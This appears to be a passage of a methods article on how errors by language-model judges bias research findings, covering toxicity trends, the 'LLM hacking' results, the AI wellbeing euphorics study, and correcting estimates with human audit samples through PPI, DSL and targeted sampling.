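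The same split applies to any comparison that is a weighted sum of labels, including the difference between two groups. It also explains why Haiku could exaggerate one pattern and understate another. In the crowd's labels, a reply was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic if the comment above it was toxic. The ratio was 1.80 in Haiku's labels, largely because Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, about three times as many as the crowd did.

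### The placebo check

Yue and Vance measure the part due to false alarms directly, by calculating the judge's slope among only the comments that people call non-toxic. Any of these comments that the judge calls toxic is a false alarm, so the slope would be zero if false alarms had nothing to do with depth. They call this slope a placebo statistic, by analogy with a placebo outcome, which the cause under study can't influence.

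Haiku's slope in this check was +1.02 points per level, against +0.01 for a single human rater. The human comparison matters because if borderline non-toxic comments were more common deep in threads, even a careful person would wrongly flag more comments there.

A similar check would work for sentiment. The researcher selects texts from both groups that people rated as neutral, say between 3.5 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and compares the judge's average score for each group's texts. If the judge scores one group's neutral texts higher, it probably has a bias between the groups.

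Noise in the human ratings can cause a small gap between the groups even if the judge is unbiased. If one group's texts are really more positive, those rated neutral include more that raters happened to score too low. With a reliability of 0.75 within each group and a true gap of 0.4 points, the true scores of the selected texts would differ by about 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points. A rater whose scores weren't used to select the texts would show this gap too, so researchers should compare the judge's gap with that rater's.

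The check also covers only the neutral part of the scale. A judge could treat neutral texts from both groups equally but still misread one group's sarcastic complaints.

### Why high agreement leaves the slope open

Judges with the same kappa can produce different slopes, because kappa depends on how many errors a judge makes, while the slope depends on where it makes them. Yue and Vance prove that, in their data, a judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

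Even a kappa of 0.9 leaves room for many errors in a large dataset. At the crowd's flag rate, a judge with that kappa can mislabel about 1.4% of the comments, or roughly 8,800 false alarms and 8,800 missed toxic comments. The judge's flag rate rises most steeply with reply depth if all the false alarms are in the deepest replies and all the missed comments are near the start of threads, and it falls most steeply if the two are swapped.

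These are worst cases, and a real judge's errors are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern. Across all the models and classifiers that Yue and Vance tested, higher kappa usually came with less distortion of the slope, and those with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the sign of a trend. Haiku's false trend isn't an example of a judge misleading despite good agreement with people, because its kappa was only about 0.25, well below the 0.43 of a single rater. Routine validation would already have given reason to doubt it.

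But when all seven language models flagged as many comments as the crowd, the two that agreed with it best, both Claude models, also distorted the slope most. Haiku had a kappa of 0.31 and showed a rise of 0.23 points per level. Gemma had a kappa of 0.26 and showed a fall of 0.22, close to the crowd's fall of 0.16 on the same comments.

### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often language models' labels lead to wrong conclusions across many kinds of text labelling. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using several plausible prompts, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if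 it differed from the one the human labels supported.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smaller ones for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The two-group formula predicts this pattern if much of the error was random, because random error hides real differences more easily than it creates false ones.

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts, and the finished study would look the same as an honest one. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the effect was real, a combination could hide it in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%.

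The 31% figure depends on a significance threshold. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues found that the error rate approached 70% for results near the threshold, and that closeness to the threshold predicted errors better than anything else they examined. The rate also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for ideology with some models, so the average is a poor guide to the error rate for sentiment. Newer models may do better.

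Of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, model accuracy accounted for only 8% and prompt wording for less than 1%. Results were still easy to manipulate because small changes in wording could push an individual result across the threshold, even though no style of prompt was reliably safer than another.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show why accuracy is such a weak safeguard. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug makes an adverse reaction more likely, with a true effect of 1.0 in a logistic regression. Three imaginary annotators then labelled which records mentioned a reaction:

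| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the drug, 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the drug, 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three annotators came closest to the drug's true level of risk. The other two had nearly the same accuracy as each other, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

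Real models differ in similar ways. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore essays from a trial in which 5,494 American pupils took part in a literacy programme or served as a control group. Human scores had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The largest came from Gemma 3 27B, whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, compared with 0.73 for the model that correlated best.

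Random error probably explains much of the general shortfall. If a judge's errors are unrelated to the groups, an effect measured in standard deviations is multiplied by about the judge's correlation with human raters. A correlation of 0.65 would reduce an effect of 0.44 to 0.29. Gemma's 0.35 is higher, which may be due to chance or a slight bias in favour of the pupils in the programme.

In the other case, an earlier study of Russian state television had found that it mentioned Russian officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Some of the eight models reproduced this finding, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B produced the opposite result. Random error can't explain this reversal, so the models must have treated good and bad news differently, for instance by inferring blame where the human coders saw none. The human labels came from crowd workers and may also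 contain errors, so the disagreement doesn't prove that these two models were wrong. But at least some of the models must have been wrong, because they contradicted one another.

### The sentiment of a model's own responses

The same reasoning applies when a language model wrote the texts and the researcher wants to learn about that model. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what it calls functional wellbeing, in which a model behaves as if some experiences were good for it and others bad. The paper doesn't claim that current models are conscious. One of its measures is the sentiment of the model's responses.

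For the main measure in *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) put two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". Williams calculated a score for each kind of conversation from many such choices, and separately asked models how happy a conversation had made them on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers also created "euphorics", texts or images optimised to make a model choose them over other experiences, and "dysphorics", which do the opposite. The images look like coloured noise to people, but models describe the euphoric ones as kittens, smiling babies and rainbows. The Center for AI Safety reports in its summary of the study that the optimisation used only the models' choices, yet the euphorics also shifted the models' self-reports and the sentiment of their responses. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*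 (2026), a blog guide to the paper, self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and sentiment rose by 0.48.

The sentiment figure is hard to interpret without the scoring method. The Center's summary doesn't specify what scored the responses or whether anyone compared the scores with human ratings, and the blog guide doesn't give the scale. A rise of 0.48 would be about a quarter of the range on a scale from −1 to 1, but only about a twelfth on a scale from 1 to 7. On the 1 to 7 scale, a d of 0.3 would account for most of the rise.

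The two-group formula nevertheless shows which judge errors matter, with ordinary responses as group A and responses after a euphoric as group B:

| Judge error | Effect on the measured rise |
|---|---|
| A constant offset | None |
| Compression | Makes the rise too small |
| Random noise | None on average |
| Extra points for the model's usual style | None, unless the euphoric changes the style |
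| Extra points for emojis, exclamation marks or pleasant subjects | Can create, enlarge or hide a rise |
| Extra points because the judge also sees the euphoric | Can create or enlarge a rise |

Showing the judge only the response, without the preceding image or text, would rule out the last of these errors. If any strange image made the model write in a way that the judge overrated, scores would rise after both euphorics and dysphorics, and comparing the two would cancel the error. The comparison wouldn't cancel a bias towards emojis and pleasant subjects, since euphorics probably make both more common and dysphorics make them rarer.

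Errors by a sentiment judge could not have produced the other results. The models gave their self-reports as numbers, so there was no text to misread. The blog guide describes another experiment, in which a model repeatedly chose between four options without knowing which one would show it a euphoric image. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

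A rise in sentiment can also be real without showing how the model fares. Human raters, like the judge, would score a response about kittens and rainbows as positive. One of the text euphorics consists of phrases such as "warm sunlight filtering through leaves", and a language model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it. Validating the judge against human ratings would not detect the error of treating a text's tone as evidence about its writer, because the judge would have scored the tone correctly.

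Ren and colleagues argue mainly from the agreement between their measures. If expressions of pleasure and pain were meaningless mimicry, they reason, there would be no reason for optimised choices to change self-reports and sentiment as well. The measures also agree more closely in larger models. The researchers could predict a model's choices from its internal activity almost as accurately as from a statistical model fitted to the choices themselves (82.9% against 84.6%). They take this as evidence that the preferences aren't just a product of the output text.

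Williams accepts that such studies have found internal states that influence what models do, but argues that the studies don't show these states work like pleasure and pain. The tests don't adequately separate valence from a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, a description of someone's feelings or role-play. A model could choose the conversation that a cheerful assistant would be expected to prefer, report a matching number and write in a matching tone. Larger models would probably do this more consistently, so the growing agreement between the measures is consistent with both valence and role-play. That agreement is also only moderate so far, with an average correlation of 0.47 between self-reports and choices across 42 models.

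An Anthropic study that Williams also discusses makes the distinction even harder to draw. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal representations for the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories. Even if positive feeling in a response matched something inside the model, it could therefore reflect the emotion of the smiling baby in the picture rather than the assistant's.

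The agreement among the three measures counts against the idea that a faulty sentiment judge produced the results, because two of the measures don't use one. It is much weaker evidence for pleasure, since all three could depend on the model's idea of what a happy assistant would say. The sentiment measure would be more informative if the responses were unrelated to the image, such as explanations of a tax form, and if people scored a sample of them without knowing which ones followed a euphoric.

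## Correcting a finding with a sample of human ratings

A biased judge can still support a sound conclusion if people rate an audit sample, which the researcher draws at random, with known probabilities, from the texts the judge scored. The researcher measures the judge's average error in that sample and subtracts it from the result for all the texts. A validation sample of unusually clear texts could show a much smaller error than the judge makes on the other texts.

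Suppose a judge scores 10,000 posts on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 4.80 and a standard deviation of 1.67. People rate 200 randomly drawn posts. Their scores average 0.35 points below the judge's for the same posts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.70. The corrected mean is 4.80 − 0.35 = 4.45, with a standard error of

√(0.70²/200 + 1.67²/10,000) = 0.052

The 95% interval runs from 4.35 to 4.55. The judge's scores alone would give an interval from 4.77 to 4.83, which is much narrower but centered on the wrong value.

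An estimate from the 200 human ratings alone, which have a standard deviation of 1.5, would have a standard error of 0.106, about twice that of the corrected estimate. Matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 820 human ratings. The corrected estimate is more precise because the gap between judge and raters varies much less from post to post than the ratings themselves do. The second term under the root treats the 10,000 posts as a sample from a larger stream, and it drops out if the claim concerns only those 10,000.

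### Auditing both groups

For a comparison, the researcher corrects each group's mean with that group's own average error. Suppose half of the posts come from each of two parties, and people rate 100 posts from each:

| | Party A | Party B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 4.65 | 4.95 | 0.30 |
| Raters minus judge, audited posts | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Corrected mean | 4.45 | 4.45 | 0.00 |

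After correction, the gap is zero, with a standard error of about 0.10. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.20 to 0.20 and excludes the gap of 0.30 found in the judge's ratings. The standard error is twice that of the overall mean because each correction uses only half the audit sample and the variances of the two corrections add.

Subtracting the overall error of 0.35 from both means would have left the false gap at 0.30. If only Party A had been audited, applying its correction to both parties would also have left the gap at 0.30, and applying it to Party A alone would have widened the gap to 0.50.

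A simple random sample may also contain too few texts from a small group. If Party B had written only 5% of the posts, about 10 of the 200 audited posts would be from Party B, and the standard error of its correction would be 0.22. The researcher can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of texts from each group. To correct a trend, the researcher audits texts from its full range and subtracts the slope of the judge's errors from the slope of the judge's scores.

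### Three estimators

Survey statisticians have long used this correction under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a mean, their estimator is

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ J − (1/n) Σ (J − H)

The first sum covers all N texts and the second covers the n audited texts. J is the judge's score and H is the human score. As in the example, the standard error is the square root of s²/n + s_J²/N, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the human and judge scores, and s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores.

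Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. A poor judge widens the interval without biasing the estimate. Its basic form does assume that the audited texts and the rest come from the same population, and that the sample is large enough for the usual normal approximation.

The judge must also be independent of the audited texts, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches the audit ratings breaks this independence, because that prompt's errors will tend to be smaller on the audited texts than on the others. Using audited texts as examples in the prompt causes the same problem. The researcher therefore needs a separate set of rated texts for developing the prompt.

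Plain PPI can be less precise than the human ratings alone. If the judge's scores and the human scores have the same spread, this happens when their correlation is below about 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this with a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge's scores count:

corrected mean = mean of H in the audit + λ · (mean of J in all texts − mean of J in the audit)

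With λ = 0 the judge's scores have no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is plain PPI. The best value for a mean is

λ = Cov(H, J) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(J)]

In the example, the correlation is about 0.91 and λ is 0.80. If the audited posts had a judge mean of 4.90 and a human mean of 4.55, plain PPI would give 4.45 and PPI++, which adds tuning, would give 4.47. Tuning lowers the standard error from 0.052 to 0.046, and it helps more when the judge is weak. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points for both judge and human ratings, the standard error would be 0.126 with plain PPI, 0.106 with the human ratings alone and 0.101 with PPI++. In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human ratings alone, but in small samples the estimate of λ is uncertain.

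Here the correlation is the right statistic, because it determines how much human work the judge saves. With the best λ, the variance of the corrected estimate is that of the human-only mean multiplied by 1 − r²/(1 + n/N). In an audit of 200 texts out of 10,000, the 200 ratings become as informative as about 970 ratings used alone if the correlation is 0.9, 385 if it is 0.7, and 265 if it is 0.5. A low correlation makes the correction less useful but doesn't invalidate it.

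Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, gives every text a corrected score:

corrected score = g + (R/π) · (H − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human score, R is 1 for audited texts and 0 for the rest, and π is the text's probability of entering the audit. The researcher trains a statistical model on the audited texts to predict the human score from the judge's score and other useful variables, such as length or group. The researcher splits the texts into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no text's own rating affects its prediction.

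The corrected scores can look absurd. If π is 0.02, an audited post with a prediction of 4.4 and a human score of 5 has a corrected score of 4.4 + 50 × 0.6 = 34.4, while an unaudited post with the same prediction keeps its 4.4. The added 30 represents the errors of about 50 similar posts, most of which nobody rated. Individual corrected scores are meaningless, but averages and regressions computed from them are right apart from sampling error.

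DSL requires the researcher to know π, the probability of being sampled for human rating, for every text, and π must be above zero. It may vary between texts, so the researcher can sample rare or difficult ones more often. This excludes texts that weren't available when the researcher drew the sample, such as next year's posts. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. DSL restored the correct coverage.

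### Why pooled error rates make things worse

An older method uses a validation sample to estimate the judge's overall true-positive and false-positive rates, then corrects the result with them. For a trend in toxicity, the researcher divides the judge's slope by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This undoes the shrinkage that random errors cause but also magnifies any differential error.

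In the study by Yue and Vance, for example, Claude Haiku's ratings showed a false rise in toxicity of 0.93 percentage points per reply level. Dividing that by the difference between Haiku's two rates increases it to 2.02 points.

For valence too, dividing a measured gap by the judge's compression b gives the true gap plus d/b, where d is the number of extra points the judge gives one group. If the true gap is zero, d is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the correction turns a false gap of 0.3 points into one of 0.5.

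Yue and Vance simulated this correction with 2,000 human labels for hundreds of combinations of model, dataset and trend. In 56% of the combinations where they could calculate the correction, it moved the estimate further from the human result. In the median combination, none of the corrected 95% intervals contained the human result. The correction helps if errors are unrelated to the comparison, but researchers can't tell from the overall error rates whether they are.

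### How the corrections perform

PPI and DSL are both unbiased in large samples, but that doesn't show which is better with a few hundred ratings. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared them on four datasets, one about sentiment. People had already labelled every text, so the researchers could compute the correct regression coefficients, then hide most of the labels and test how closely each method recovered the coefficients. The automatic labels came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3, Phi-4 and the older model BERT.

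On average, both methods came closer to the right coefficients than the same number of human labels alone, and DSL usually came closest. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL did worse than both PPI and the human labels alone at every sample size. The researchers ruled out several explanations without finding the cause. They used at least 200 human labels throughout because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

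Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of reducing wrong conclusions, including DSL. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An uncorrected analysis misses fewer effects because it treats thousands of judge labels as if they were right, which makes its intervals too narrow, so it finds more effects, both real and false. In the party example, a real gap of 0.2 points would be significant only about half the time after correction.

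Baumann and colleagues also found that using only 100 human labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without correction. But even 1,000 human labels alone led to a wrong conclusion for about 20% of hypotheses. Researchers who can't collect enough human ratings may be unable to answer their question.

Researchers can get more from the same ratings by keeping the judge's probabilities instead of only its top label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in three datasets, which covered opinion in news sentences, hate speech and types of protest. They ran each analysis once with the full probabilities and once with only the most likely category.

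The probabilities gave more accurate regression coefficients in all nine comparisons when corrected with human ratings, but in only five without correction. Using them reduced the typical error by 3 to 21% with a PPI-style correction and by 1 to 4% with DSL. The reduction was smaller with DSL because its prediction model already removes some of the judge's error. For opinion and protest, keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels DSL needed by about 6 to 12%. For hate speech, the reduction was smaller and sometimes close to zero.

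The protest data also show why tuning matters. The untuned PPI-style correction had errors of 5.2 to 5.4 percentage points when it used only top labels, no better than the 5.2 points for human labels alone. When it used probabilities, its errors were 4.4 to 4.5 points.

Atreja and colleagues found that asking older models for probabilities made the top label worse. Wang and Li's comparison doesn't test for this effect because they took both versions from the same answer. For valence, the closest equivalent is to record the average over the model's possible answers instead of a single sampled number.

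### Choosing which texts people rate

A uniform random sample wastes ratings on texts that hardly affect the result or that the judge almost certainly scored correctly. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, concentrates the human labels elsewhere:

1. Score every comment with the judge and a few cheap classifiers.
2. Have people label a small pilot sample.
3. Train a model to predict the human label from these scores and the comment's place in the conversation.
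4. Draw more comments in four waves, retraining the model before each wave.
5. Add up the model's predictions for all comments, and correct them with the sampled errors, each divided by the comment's sampling probability.

The probability of drawing a comment in step 4 is roughly proportional to

|w| · √[p(1 − p)]

where w is the comment's weight in the trend and p is its predicted probability of being toxic. Comments far from the average depth have large weights in the depth trend, and p(1 − p) is largest when the model is most uncertain. Part of each wave is a uniform random draw, so that every comment has some chance of selection even if the model is wrongly sure about it.

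Yue and Vance tested the method in simulated audits of seven fully labelled collections of comments, with 500 audits for each setting:

| Method | Average coverage, 250 labels | Lowest coverage, 250 labels | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | – |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Human labels alone | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |

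Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the result from all the human labels. The widths are for trends estimated with 1,000 to 8,000 labels. Narrowing an interval to 0.75 times its width by adding labels alone would take about 1.8 times as many.

PPI++ and human labels alone both have poor coverage because some trends depend heavily on a few comments in short threads, and a uniform sample of 250 may contain almost none of them. Comparing the average valence of two large groups doesn't have this problem, because every text in a group counts equally, so targeted sampling would probably help less there.

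About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend, because the interval still extended 0.16 points on either side of the estimate.

Some researchers would rather collect ratings until the interval is narrow enough, but ordinary 95% intervals aren't reliable if the decision to stop depends on the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides intervals for averages that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The method also sends raters more of the texts whose human labels are hard to predict. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative.

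### When the human ratings are noisy or biased

All of these methods correct the judge towards the audit ratings, including any errors in them. Random errors in valence ratings are less of a problem than systematic ones, because they average out, although they widen the interval. Suppose three people rated each of the 200 posts in the first example, and each person's rating was typically 1 point away from the post's true score. These random errors would account for about two thirds of the variance of the differences. Spreading the same 600 ratings over 600 posts, with one rater each, would lower the standard error from 0.052 to 0.047. Some posts still need several raters, because otherwise researchers can't estimate how reliable the ratings are.

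When a majority vote sets the labels, the number of raters can change the quantity being measured. In the toxicity data, a reply was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic after a toxic comment when the labels came from all the raters, but 1.63 times as likely when they came from one rater per comment. Context also matters. Raters who saw the comment being answered called 1.2% of replies toxic, while those who saw only the reply called 7.2% toxic. A study therefore has to set the number of raters and what they see before the audit starts.

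Errors that raters share don't average out. If people also score politely worded complaints too high, a correction based on their ratings will leave that part of the judge's bias in place. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extended DSL in July 2026 to deal with this by adding a layer of expert decisions. Two ordinary coders label every audited text, and an expert decides the label for a random part of the audit sample. The corrected label is

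g + (R/π) · [μ − g + (V/ρ) · (A − μ)]

As before, g is a prediction for every text, and π is the probability of an audit. The new term μ is a better prediction that also uses the two coders' labels. A is the expert's label, V is 1 if the expert reviewed the text and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability of that review. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the judge's.

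Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 records with a true effect of 1, auditing 10% of them. Ordinary DSL, with the coders' majority label taken as correct, underestimated the effect by at least 0.4, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. Taking the majority label didn't help because the coders tended to be wrong about the same difficult records. Using only the expert's labels removed the bias but left the coders' labels unused. The new method also removed the bias. Its typical error was 17% smaller than with expert labels alone in the easiest scenario, 10% smaller in a more realistic one and about the same in the hardest. The method gave similar results on Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks.

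In the settings studied, auditing 10 to 20% of the texts and sending 10 to 25% of the audited texts to an expert worked well. Experts should mainly review texts on which the coders disagree, but they should also review a random sample of the rest, since two coders can agree and both be wrong.

The method handles only yes-or-no labels so far, but the same nesting works for a mean. Suppose an expert re-rates 50 of the 200 audited posts and scores them 0.10 points higher on average than the raters did, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected mean rises from 4.45 to 4.55, and its standard error grows to about 0.09 if the expert's differences from the raters are unrelated to the raters' differences from the judge. The standard error is larger because part of the correction now relies on only 50 posts.

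An expert's bias remains in the corrected result, and for sentiment it isn't obvious who the expert is. If the study is about the writers' own feelings, the writers are the best choice. If it is about how readers perceive a text, a broader panel of readers may be better than any expert.

### What to decide and what to report

The size of the audit depends on how precise the conclusion must be. To estimate a gap between two groups to within m points, with differences that have a standard deviation of s, each group needs about

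n = 2 · (1.96 · s / m)²

audited texts. With s = 0.7 and m = 0.1, that is about 380 texts per group. A pilot sample can supply s. The researcher should draw the audit texts by computer from the full list and record each one's probability of selection, because reconstructing the probabilities later may be impossible.

Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores, because this could pull their own scores towards the judge's. As far as the text allows, they also shouldn't know which group or condition it belongs to, and they should receive texts from all groups in one random order. They should have the same instructions and context as the judge, unless the judge lacked something that readers normally have. Researchers also have to guard against raters who let a language model do the rating.

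Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. If the researcher changes the prompt after looking at the audit ratings, the new scores need a fresh audit sample. As a check, the researcher can also correct a second judge's scores with the same audit. The two corrected estimates should be close even if the raw ones aren't.

The report should give the judge's agreement with the raters, its signed error and the standard deviation of the differences for each group, along with the raters' agreement with one another. A name-swap or rewording test belongs beside these figures. It can reveal why the judge favours one group, whereas the audit measures how much the bias matters in the actual texts. The main result is the corrected estimate with its interval, next to the uncorrected one. For the two parties, the report could read:

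A language model scored 5,000 posts from each of two parties. Three raters, who saw neither the party nor the model's scores, rated 100 random posts from each. On average, the model scored Party A's posts 0.20 points higher than the raters did and Party B's 0.50 points higher. In the model's original scores, Party B's posts were 0.30 points more positive than Party A's. Subtracting the average error for each party reduced this difference to 0.00 points (95% interval −0.20 to 0.20).

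This result rules out the gap that the judge reported, but a real difference of 0.15 points in either direction still fits the data. A study that compares several pairs of groups with one audit sample should widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.
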